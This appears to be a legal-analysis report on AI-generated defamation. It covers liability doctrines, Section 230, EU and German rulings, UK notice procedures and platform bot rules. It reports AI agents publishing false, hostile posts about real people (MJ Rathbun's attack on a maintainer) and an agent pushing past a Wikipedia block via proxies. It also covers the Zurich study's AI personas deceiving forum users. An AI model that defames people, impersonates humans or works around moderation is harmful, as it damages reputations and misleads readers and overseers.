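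Google's summary linked to several sources, but Wolf River says in its complaint that none of them contained what Google claimed. As another precaution, Google could perhaps have had a program compare each accusation with the linked pages and remove any accusation they did not support. An expert would have to testify about how well such a check works and how many true statements it would remove by mistake. Walters had offered no such evidence.

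The same check wouldn't have protected the builder, because the agent had found a real court report about another man. To avoid that error, the agent would have to compare ages, addresses or middle names, or leave out accusations whenever it could not tell two people apart. A design that is reasonable for an AI search summary may therefore be careless for an agent that writes profiles.

This approach also does little for politicians and celebrities, who must prove actual malice, because a badly designed system usually shows only negligence. Starbuck tries to avoid this problem by alleging that Google designed its AI to harm him on purpose. If he could prove that, he would easily meet the higher standard, but so far the allegation rests on the chatbot's own output.

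Operators also make design choices. A court could compare the woman's set-up with easy alternatives, such as an instruction never to mention criminal records. But agent operators have few established customs so far, so both sides could plausibly claim to know what a reasonable operator does.

### The operator who never looks

Suppose the woman now tells the agent to write about anybody in the town, to answer critics however it likes and not to bother her. She never opens the website again. In the same week, the agent posts false accusations of bribery against the builder and the mayor.

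The builder needs to prove only negligence, and her failure to read the statements is part of his evidence. A reasonable person who knew that models make errors about little-known people would probably have read at least the accusations of crime. Her best reply is that the risk seemed small to her. A jury would decide whether that was reasonable, and the answer does not depend on whether she had any opinion about the builder.

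The mayor has to prove actual malice. The defendant's lawyer would rely on *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), in which a candidate for office in Louisiana gave a televised speech and read out, without checking it, a union member's accusation that a deputy sheriff had taken money. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself. The claimant must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. The Court acknowledged that this test could encourage publishers not to ask questions, but accepted that in order to protect discussion of public affairs. A defendant who has never read a post can't have had doubts about it, so the test seems to protect her completely.

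But the Court also said that a claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade a jury if the defendant made the story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or had obvious reasons to doubt his informant. The mayor could argue that an agent is an informant of this kind, because everyone knows that language models invent facts. The woman's lawyer would reply that someone who prints an anonymous tip at least knows what it says, while the woman knew only that the agent sometimes made mistakes. Walters argued that OpenAI's general knowledge that its chatbot could hallucinate proved actual malice, and the Georgia judge rejected that argument.

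The reply is weaker for an agent that posts constantly. Suppose one post in 20 contains a serious falsehood and the errors are independent. Each post is then 95% likely to be free of one, so the woman has no particular reason to doubt it. But over 100 posts, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. She can be almost certain that her website will defame somebody without suspecting any particular sentence. The *St. Amant* test concerns doubts about the statement that harmed the claimant, so on a plain reading this near-certainty is not enough. A court could extend the rule to people who set up a process they know will produce falsehoods, but it would then have to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to a newspaper, which also knows it will print some errors in a year.

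*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) offers the mayor a narrower route. An Ohio newspaper published a source's accusation that a candidate for judge had used improper promises in a campaign against his rival. The candidate denied it and gave the newspaper a tape recording that could have helped test the story. Nobody there listened to the tape, and the reporters didn't interview the witness best placed to confirm or refute the accusation. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper. Failure to investigate alone would not have been enough, but the jury could find that the newspaper had purposely avoided the truth.

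The newspaper already had reasons for suspicion when it chose not to look. The woman who stops reading her website because she is bored is not deliberately avoiding the truth. Her position changes if the mayor's office emails her under the subject line "False bribery claim on your site" and she deletes the message unopened so that she can later deny knowing about it. If the agent then repeats the accusation, the mayor has a good argument under *Harte-Hanks*. The mayor would also have one if the agent had messaged her before posting to say that it could not confirm the story, and she had told it to post anyway and stop asking. A message she never saw would help the mayor much less.

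The agent's memory might contain a news report that clears the mayor, which it saved an hour before posting the accusation and which the woman knew nothing about. An employer can often be held to know what its employees know, but an agent is not an employee, and the "brought home" rule requires a responsible person to have had the guilty knowledge. The saved report resembles the articles in the *Times*'s files, which the people who accepted the advertisement never consulted. It would be poor evidence of actual malice, though good evidence that the agent was set up carelessly.

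Her ignorance could also reduce what the builder wins, because he may need to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages. Without proof of a loss, he could win on negligence and still receive very little.

MJ Rathbun's operator left messages that fit this pattern, including the instruction to "act more professional". They suggest the operator knew people objected to the agent's behaviour, but not that the operator doubted any particular statement about Shambaugh. As a private person, Shambaugh could use the messages as evidence of carelessness, but they would probably not be enough to prove fault if a court treated him as a public figure.

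## When hosts and AI companies must answer or take the statement down

The builder may never find the woman whose agent called him a convicted criminal, but he can easily find the blogging service that carries the post. Whether the service must act on his complaint depends mainly on the country. An American host can usually ignore it without legal risk. A host in the European Union may become liable if it ignores the complaint, and a host in England may have to remove the post if nobody will take responsibility for it by name.

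### Section 230, step by step

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. The statute protects a defendant against a defamation claim if three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which covers practically every website, app and search engine.
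2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the statement, as a defamation claim normally does.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the statement.

Disputes about AI mostly concern the last condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one statement can have several providers. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this definition to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, by asking whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site lost its protection for a questionnaire that made users disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, but kept it for a blank box where users could write what they liked.

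Section 230 protects a host even after someone complains about a post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody had posted advertisements on AOL that offered offensive T-shirts and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and he received a flood of abusive calls. He complained to AOL, which was slow to act. Another federal appeals court held that AOL was still protected, because a service that became liable once it was notified would have a reason to delete anything that anyone objected to.

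### The host, the model provider and the search engine

The blogging service has a strong defence against the builder because it stored the profile but wrote none of it. In 2025 a Texas appeal court, quoted in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, described Section 230 as generally barring libel claims against an entity that "merely passively permits the publishing" of someone else's content. The builder could object that an agent is not a person or entity, so nobody else supplied the words. That objection is unlikely to work, since a court could find that the woman or the model provider supplied them. The defence is much weaker for a platform that runs its own agent and lets it post.

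The model provider can't easily claim that someone else supplied the accusation, because its system composed the sentence.

A search engine is protected when it shows a link to the woman's website with a short extract. If its AI summary invents a conviction, the search engine is in the same position as the model provider. A summary that accurately repeats the agent's accusation is harder to classify. The search engine chose the wording, but the part that makes it defamatory came from the woman's website, which favours the search engine under the *Roommates.com* test.

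The operator could also try to use Section 230, since it covers users. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that it protected a woman who had reposted another person's article to internet newsgroups. The operator would argue that she too only passed on words that someone else, the model provider, had supplied. But she chose the subject and told the agent to write about it, so she was probably responsible for the profile at least in part. If a court did accept her argument, the builder would have only the model provider left to sue.

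### Should Section 230 cover what a model writes?

One argument for protecting model providers is that a model only recombines text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* calls this the "remix" argument and argues that it should fail when the false information existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they have encountered before, and are still liable for libel.

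Another argument is that the user causes the output by typing the prompt, and the provider only offers a neutral tool. This works fairly well when somebody asks a model to write a lie about a neighbour, but badly when the prompt is "publish a profile of one builder every night", because the user hasn't asked for anything false.

There is also a practical argument for protection. Without it, providers might stop their models from discussing real people at all, and small developers could not afford to defend the lawsuits. But Reason reports Volokh's warning that immunity for libellous output would leave the victim with no recourse against anyone. This applies most to chatbots, where the provider is usually the only defendant, while someone defamed by an agent may still be able to sue the operator. Reason also quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, as saying that it "will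 not be a defense" for unlawful content that ChatGPT creates. His opinion doesn't bind courts, but it is consistent with the statute's words "in whole or in part".

American courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers AI output. Neither the decision in *Walters* nor the July 2026 ruling in *Starbuck* was based on it. In *Garcia*, the companion chatbot case, the judge declined at that stage to resolve defences based on treating the defendants as publishers, according to Quinn Emanuel.

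The closest ruling came in a suit over investment advertisements, including one that appeared to show a well-known bank strategist promoting a trading group. The court let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud go ahead (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), which calls the case *Bouck*, explains the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. It also stresses that the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true and that the ruling does not bind other courts. If the theory survives, a blogging service that offers an AI writing tool could lose its Section 230 protection for accusations the tool adds, while a service that only stores text would be unaffected.

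Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover false text, so the builder cannot use it.

### Notice and action in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content stored by a user if the host does not know about it, or removes it promptly after learning of it. Whether content is illegal depends on national law, so a German court would apply German rules on reputation.

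Every host must offer an electronic way to report content. The builder's notice should give the exact web address, explain why the post is illegal, and include his name, his email address and a statement that he is acting in good faith. The notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal post only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice that only says "this is a lie" may not be enough, so he should attach the criminal record certificate and the court report to this notice too.

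The host must then make a timely and careful decision and tell the builder. If a larger platform refuses, he can use its internal complaint system or take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. He can also go to court, because the exemption does not prevent a judge from ordering a host to remove content.

The DSA forbids governments and courts to impose a general duty to monitor what users store, so a court can't order a blogging service to check every agent's post for libel. The court can order the service to remove a particular falsehood. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed such orders to cover equivalent posts too, provided they differ so little from the original that the host doesn't have to assess each one afresh. An agent that rewrites the accusation every night, adding new details, could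 soon produce posts the order doesn't cover, even if no one intended it to.

### What *Russmedia* adds

The Court of Justice created another way to hold hosts responsible in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. An unknown person had used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The marketplace deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

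Prompt removal would normally satisfy the hosting rules, but the Court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the woman's personal data, that is, it helped decide why and how her data were used. One reason was that its terms let it copy, change and distribute advertisements for its own purposes. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, it should have refused the advertisement unless the advertiser could show the described person's explicit consent or another legal ground. The hosting exemption was no defence to a breach of these duties, and the Court did not regard the checks as general monitoring.

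This could matter a lot for anonymous agents, since a host cannot make such a check without knowing who is posting. But the duty to check in advance applies only to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. Criminal convictions come under a separate article of data protection law, so the ruling does not clearly cover the builder, and guesses about Shambaugh's insecurity would be hard to classify as sensitive data. A blogging service that claims no right to reuse its customers' posts could also argue that it is not a controller.

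### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The fullest European ruling on AI-generated false statements came on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. A Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its subsidiaries had asked Munich Regional Court I (2026) for an injunction against Google. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". In January, such searches produced AI Overviews that opened with "Yes" and falsely linked the companies to fraud and to subscriptions that customers did not know they had taken out. The system had mixed in information about other firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

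The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and so had to act only when someone told it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited its liability in this way for autocomplete in 2013 and for search results in 2018. The Munich judges declined to extend those precedents. PPC Land (2026) groups their reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements under three heads:

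1. **Wording and structure.** The overviews answered the question in their own words and arranged the answer under their own headings, with a list of typical scams and advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
2. **Claims found in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms. The judges gave this particular weight.
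3. **A gap in protection.** The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for a falsehood that took some checking to detect.

The judges added that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, but need search results to find anything. Google could also compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google must do this only after a complaint. It therefore did not accept Google's reliance on the DSA's hosting exemption. The order did not depend on fault either, as the official German text, LG München I (2026), states.

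Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this by invoking the "front-page reader" of German press law, who reads a headline but not the article. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges reasoned that an AI Overview is equally self-contained, and that the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. This is almost the opposite of *Walters*, where the judge expected the reader to verify the answer. PPC Land reports that the overviews were labeled as AI-generated, so in Munich at least, that label was not enough to protect Google.

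The court treated some of the claims as opinion, such as the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices, but banned them anyway because they were based on the invented link to other firms. It also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and no person held it. That reasoning could help Shambaugh, since the agent that attacked him wrote mostly opinion. It would help him less if the agent's operator turned out to share its views.

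The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, and the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it. They also objected to a statement about unethical selling, but neither overview contained it. At most, readers might have inferred it, and the court would not ban an inference that readers did not have to draw.

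Google must pay 80% of the court costs. Each time it violates the injunction, it faces a penalty of up to €250,000 or detention of its managers for up to six months. The penalty is meant to enforce the injunction, not to compensate the publishers, who received no damages. The offending texts had already disappeared, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not given a binding promise and its system might generate them again.

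The injunction is preliminary. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and planned to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual, so Google could challenge that theory on appeal.

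The suggestion that Google should compare its overviews with their sources may be hard to carry out. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews answered correctly but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. A filter that removed every unsupported sentence would therefore remove many true ones. Applying it only to accusations against named people and companies would be more realistic.

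### Frankfurt, Berlin and Hamburg

Other German courts have been more cautious about AI search. In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a claim by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about a medical procedure. PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but found that this one was not false when read in full. The case concerned competition, not reputation, so it conflicts with the Munich ruling less than it may appear to. It shows that a claimant who objects to one sentence may lose if the rest of the answer corrects it.

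A Berlin court disagreed more directly on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges saw AI summaries as summaries of other people's websites and expected users to understand them that way. They declined to treat the text as the search engine's own commercial communication. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so a court could follow both rulings, but Grünecker finds Berlin's approach closer to traditional European internet law.

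The German decision most relevant to agents is older and much shorter. On 6 August 2025, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok replied publicly in German to a user on X and falsely listed the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended on state funding. Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), banned the statement the following month. It held that xAI, as the account's operator, had to answer for the AI's posts because it had made them its own by presenting them there. The judges did not think users would discount a post because a machine wrote it. They thought readers trusted Grok more because it described its answers as based on facts.

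This reasoning fits the woman with the website better than the Munich ruling does. Unlike Google, she doesn't control the model's algorithms, but she does run the account on which the accusation appears. A German court could also order her to stop without finding her careless. Still, the Hamburg order is only three pages long, the court held no oral hearing, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. The main proceedings were still to come, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. xAI had also built the model itself, so the court did not have to consider an operator who rents one.

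If Google's AI Overview repeated the woman's false profile of the builder, the claims would have a real source, so the strongest reason in the Munich ruling would not apply. The builder could also sue the woman, at least in theory, which weakens the argument about a gap in protection. But Google might still lose. It told the Munich court that some of the claims in that case reflected customer reviews, and the judges held it responsible for them because it had put them into its own words.

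### England's defence for websites

Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, a website in England and Wales that carries other people's posts has a defence if it shows that it did not post the statement itself. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that they could not identify the poster, that they sent the website a proper notice, and that the website did not follow the required procedure. Identifying the poster means having enough information to sue them, which an account name such as "crabby-rathbun" does not provide.

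The procedure, which government regulations set out, works like this for an anonymous post:

1. The victim explains in the notice what is defamatory and which facts are wrong or which opinions lack support, and confirms that he cannot identify the poster.
2. The website forwards the notice to the poster within 48 hours. If it has no way to contact the poster, it must remove the post within that time.
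3. The poster has five days to agree to removal, or to refuse and give the website a full name and postal address.
4. If the poster does not reply or leaves out those details, the website must remove the post within another 48 hours.
5. If the poster refuses and gives the details, the post can stay up. The website passes the details on only with the poster's consent, and otherwise the victim has to ask a court for them.

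The website follows these steps to keep its defence. It does not have to decide whether the post is true. This makes the system quick, but it also lets people get accurate posts taken down when the anonymous authors are afraid to give their names.

When the poster is an agent, the notice may go to an email account that only the agent reads. If the agent ignores the notice, the post comes down. But it could also reply with an invented name and address, which language models produce easily. The website can treat details as missing if they are obviously false, but an ordinary name with a real street would probably pass. The agent might also agree to removal and then publish a new version. The regulations partly address this: if a website has already removed the same statement by the same poster twice, it must remove it within 48 hours the next time, without asking the poster again.

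Section 5 does not define who operates a website. If the woman's blog has its own address on a blogging service, the service could say that she operates the website and that it only stores the files. It would then rely on a separate hosting exemption, which resembles the EU's and ends once the service knows of the unlawful content.

### Correcting and erasing personal data

People can also challenge a false statement under data protection law, without having to prove damage to their reputation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask a controller to correct or erase data about them. Companies cannot use these rights, so the Munich publishers had to rely on other law.

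Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of a very serious crime against his own family, and included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine.

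By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about Holmen. noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model, and that a warning about mistakes does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. The complaint has led to no widely reported decision. It also raises a technical difficulty. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block an answer but not correct it. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model "contains" a false statement that it only sometimes generates.

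An agent's blog post is easier to deal with because the false sentence is stored in a file that someone can edit. The woman could not escape data protection law by calling the website a hobby. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice applied that law to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a home-made web page. The woman might claim the exemption for journalism, but she would struggle to justify it for text that no journalist or editor had read.

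The builder can also ask Google to stop showing the post when people search for his name. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that a search engine must remove such a link if the person provides evidence that the page is clearly inaccurate, even without a court ruling against its author. The post stays online, but an employer who looks him up is much less likely to find it. This may be his most useful right when the operator is anonymous and the host is uncooperative.

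### What Shambaugh could have demanded of GitHub

GitHub hosted both the agent's blog and the comment that linked to it. In the United States, Shambaugh could only ask GitHub to enforce its own rules. Section 230 would protect GitHub if it refused, even if he could prove that the post defamed him. Even a judgment against the agent's operator might not force GitHub to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a judgment against a former client over online reviews, but the California Supreme Court refused to make Yelp remove them.

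Under EU law, he could have sent GitHub a notice and required it to make a decision. His strongest complaints would have been about the hallucinated details and the suggestion that he had rejected the code out of personal prejudice, because he could have attached the project's written policy. GitHub could reasonably have answered that the guesses about his insecurity were not obviously illegal. He might then have asked a German court to ban those guesses as opinions built on false facts. He could also have asked GitHub to erase the personal information that the agent had collected about him, though GitHub would probably have disputed that it was the data controller.

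English law would have given Shambaugh the best chance of a quick removal, at least of the comment, because GitHub clearly operates the website where it appeared. The person running the agent took six days to come forward, about as long as the section 5 procedure allows, and did so anonymously. Without that person's name and address, GitHub would have had to remove the comment to keep its defence. It might still have left the comment up if its lawyers thought Shambaugh could not prove serious harm.

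He would have needed a real connection with Germany or England, such as a home or a reputation there. Enforcement would also have been difficult outside Europe. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US statute, stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230. GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, does extensive business in Europe and could not ignore a European court, but it might comply by hiding the post only from European readers. A small American host with no assets abroad could leave the post up for everyone.

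## Platform rules for automated accounts

American law rarely forces a host to remove a false post, so a person harmed by an agent's post often has to rely on the host's own rules. Large platforms generally allow automated accounts. Their rules deal mainly with spam and disguise, and only some address false statements about private people.

### What five platforms allow

GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, require a human to create every account. That person may also run one free machine account for automated tasks and is responsible for what it does. GitHub asks for a valid email address but not a real name, so a victim may learn nothing about the owner from the account page. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies*, which are broader than most, ban content that is "libelous, defamatory, or fraudulent".

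X requires more disclosure. Under its *Automation rules*, anyone needs the company's written approval before running a bot that writes replies with AI. X also requires developers to label an automated account, state in its profile who operates it, and link it to an account that a person manages. That person can still use a pseudonym, because X's *Authenticity* (2025) does not require users to display their real identity. The same policy covers manipulated images and recordings, but not false statements in plain text. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits insults and malicious targeting, whether or not the content is true.

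On 31 March 2026, Reddit began to show an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Ordinary users may still post AI-written text, according to Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026). Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy targets networks of deceptive accounts under common control, whatever they post, so it does not cover a single agent that discloses it is an AI.

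Wikipedia is the strictest of the five. Its bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs, and the bot's user page must prominently identify its operator's account. Bots may not sort people into categories, so a bot should never add a living person to a category for convicted criminals. In March 2026, the site's editors tightened their rule on AI writing. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, from Reporters' Lab, notes that the old rule covered only new articles written from scratch.

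| Platform | Automated accounts | Label and human owner | False claims about private people | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed if a human sets them up | No label required; the owner is responsible but can stay unnamed | Covered by the ban on defamatory content | Removal of content, suspension or termination |
| X | Allowed; AI reply bots need approval | "Automated" label; operator stated in the profile | Covered only if they amount to harassment | Reduced reach, removal, suspension |
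| Meta | Not banned as such by the rule on inauthentic behaviour | Not required by that rule | Some types only | Removal of the deceptive network |
| Reddit | Allowed within its rules | "App" label; no real name required | Covered only if they amount to harassment | Human check, restriction, ban |
| Wikipedia | Allowed after approval for each task | Name normally ends in "Bot"; operator's account shown | Editors must remove damaging claims that lack a reliable source | Immediate block |

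Meta's entry reflects its *Bullying and Harassment* rules, which list particular kinds of claim, such as that somebody is lying about having been a victim of a terrorist attack. A false claim that somebody was convicted of theft is a different kind.

GitHub's and Wikipedia's rules both cover the false profile of the builder, but they apply different tests. To apply GitHub's ban, somebody has to decide whether the profile is defamatory, which may require evidence from both sides. A Wikipedia editor only has to look for a reliable source, and if there is none, the editor removes the accusation even if it is true. An encyclopedia can accept the loss of true accusations more easily than a site where people post about their own experiences, such as a dispute with a builder that no newspaper has covered.

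Social networks have long avoided judging disputes over false statements. Twitter's *Abusive behavior policy*, in a copy archived in 2016, said under the heading "User disputes and false statements" that the company did not mediate content or intervene between users. This reluctance is understandable, since a moderator in another country has no good way to find out whether, for example, a builder overcharged for a porch.

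### How an agent's post passes through moderation

Suppose the woman's agent posts its profile of the builder on a large social network. The text is courteous and well written, and mentions his "2019 conviction for theft" in the same tone as his opening hours. A typical moderation system would deal with it in six steps:

1. At sign-up, the platform asks for an email address or phone number and perhaps a puzzle that is hard for software. The woman opens the account herself, so it passes.
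2. Software watches the account's behaviour for signs of automation, such as very fast posting or repeated text. One new profile a night looks like the work of a keen local blogger.
3. Text classifiers, programs that sort posts into types, look for things like threats, insults and spam. The profile contains none.
4. Other users can report the post. Most readers have no reason to, and the builder may not know it exists.
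5. If somebody does report it, a human moderator may review it. The moderator sees a polite paragraph and a complaint that it is false, but has no court records to compare them with.
6. If the moderator removes the post, the account holder can appeal.

The polite falsehood therefore passes the first three steps almost automatically. It usually passes the fifth too, unless the person reporting it supplies evidence. The builder's only real chance is at the fourth step, which depends on him finding the post.

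The early steps stop a large amount of other material. LBC reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in a year for manipulating the platform. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land (2026). These figures mostly reflect spam and fake accounts, which platforms can detect by their volume. An agent that writes one careful post a day resembles a human user more than a spammer.

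X tightened its rules on automated replies in February 2026. Its programming interface now rejects an automated reply unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the bot (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This protects people from being pestered, and it would have stopped an agent from posting an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh as a reply to his own post on X. But an automated account may still post about someone on its own page without tagging them. That person gets no notification, so the rule could make it harder for them to discover the accusation.

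The third step is improving. Reddit's older filter, Automod, looks for words and patterns listed by moderators. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that a new tool, Rules Hub, uses language models to check whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, and that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities. Moderators choose whether the tool removes suspected violations itself or flags them for review (Android Authority, 2026). A community could write a rule against accusing private people of crimes, and a language model could probably detect such an accusation however politely the agent phrased it. But the model could not identify which accusations were false, so in a forum about local tradespeople, the rule would also remove accurate warnings about a builder who had defrauded his customers.

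Human review has a similar weakness. X acknowledges in its harassment policy that its staff sometimes need to hear from the target before they can act. The target can tell them, for example, whether an insult was a joke between friends. A moderator can at least recognise an insult by reading the post, but needs something like the builder's criminal record certificate to recognise that a claim about a conviction is false.

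Appeals exist to protect users from moderators' mistakes, and agents can use them too. After it was blocked on Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist cited policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks in its complaint about an editor. According to The Wikipedian, the agent also asked any uninvolved editor to take the complaint to the noticeboard it could no longer use. An agent can produce such a complaint in seconds, while volunteers may need an hour to answer it properly. A platform that lets agents appeal will probably have to limit how often they do so, or require the operator to appeal personally.

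### What GitHub did about MJ Rathbun

There is no public report that GitHub suspended the account that attacked Shambaugh or removed the post. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub's staff to leave the account in place to preserve a public record. According to The Shamblog, the account was "no longer active" by the time he published his fourth post. That wording fits the operator having switched the agent off at least as well as it fits action by GitHub.

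GitHub had grounds to act. Its current policies ban harassment, defamation and posting personal information without consent, and they give the company full discretion over the penalty. The hardest part would have been deciding whether sharp criticism of a maintainer's decision was harassment. The account may have complied with the rules on automation, which permit a machine account if a person creates it by hand and accepts the terms, but not if the agent registers it.

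Shambaugh's request also shows why victims don't always want removal. Deleting the account would have taken away the agent's log and activity record, which were his best evidence. It would be better for the host to hide a disputed post from the public and keep a copy for the person it is about. The builder would probably want this, because he needs the page as evidence but doesn't want customers to read it.

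Blocking an agent on one platform also does little to stop it from publishing on another. TomWikiAssist published its account of the Wikipedia editors on a blog hosted by GitHub, as MJ Rathbun had done with its attack. Wikipedia's volunteers could stop the agent from editing Wikipedia, but they had no control over what it wrote about them elsewhere.

### The Zurich experiment and other detection tests

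A platform can enforce rules about automated accounts only if it can recognise those accounts. In the best-known test of this, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview without the subjects' knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds, so deltas provide a measure of persuasion.

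The researchers had language models write replies to people's posts. For some replies, another model first guessed the person's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from their earlier posts, to tailor the argument to them. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, and the forum's moderators later published a list of 13 of the accounts. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people describing invented experiences. Willison reproduces part of the instructions, which forbade the model to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

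The experiment came to light in April 2025 because the researchers disclosed it. According to the Washington Post (Ho, 2025), they notified the forum's moderators as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, and the moderators then warned the forum's 3.8 million users. Reddit called the work "improper and highly unethical". In a draft paper they later decided not to publish, the researchers reported that no user had ever voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

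That is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds. The forum discourages people from publicly accusing each other of bad faith, so some readers may have had doubts and kept quiet. Reddit also said that its own systems had detected many of the accounts, presumably from their behaviour, since nobody was complaining about the text. And the researchers said they had checked each comment by hand before posting it, which an agent's operator may never do. Willison also objects to the study's main finding, that the AI comments were several times more persuasive than human ones, because people might well be more persuasive too if they were allowed to invent a personal history to suit their argument.

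Still, the experiment suggests that readers are poor at spotting a well-written machine comment when they aren't looking for one. Other studies from 2025 found that detection depends heavily on who is looking. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen had people chat with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. They picked GPT-4.5, playing a human character, 73% of the time. By contrast, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that the majority vote of five heavy users of such tools misjudged only one of 300 articles.

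Wikipedia relies on readers of the second kind. Its volunteers maintain a guide to the signs of AI writing, and they recognised TomWikiAssist by its prose within about a week. Wikipedia's older bot defences had missed the agent because they are designed to detect fast, high-volume editing, and it edited at a human pace. In September 2026 the English edition also began warning users who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot. This will catch careless students, but not agents that submit text directly to the site without pasting it.

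These tests check whether a machine wrote the text. To enforce a rule on automated accounts, a platform needs to know whether a machine runs the account. AI-written text doesn't establish that, because many people now use AI to polish or translate their posts. Timing is often a better clue, as it was in the Shambaugh case.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, has the opposite problem of people posing as machines. Tsinghua University's estimate that humans were behind 54% of its activity also relied on timing. OpenClaw agents run on a regular schedule, so the study treated irregular gaps between posts as a sign of human involvement. Shambaugh points out that such a figure doesn't show whether people typed the posts themselves or only told their agents what to write. Some of the irregular gaps may not involve a person at all, since an agent that replies whenever somebody mentions it will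 also post at irregular times. Gizmodo, which reported in March that Meta had recently bought Moltbook, likewise described most of the site's content as at least directed by humans.

Confusion between human and automated accounts matters to the victim of a false post because a person can blame a bot for a deliberate lie, and an agent can pass as a local resident whom readers have no special reason to doubt.

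### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when agents are rare. If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are agents, a detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the humans would flag 950 agents and 1,980 humans.

- It flags 950 of the 1,000 agents and misses 50.
- It also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 humans.
- Of the 2,930 flagged accounts, 950 are agents, or about 32%.

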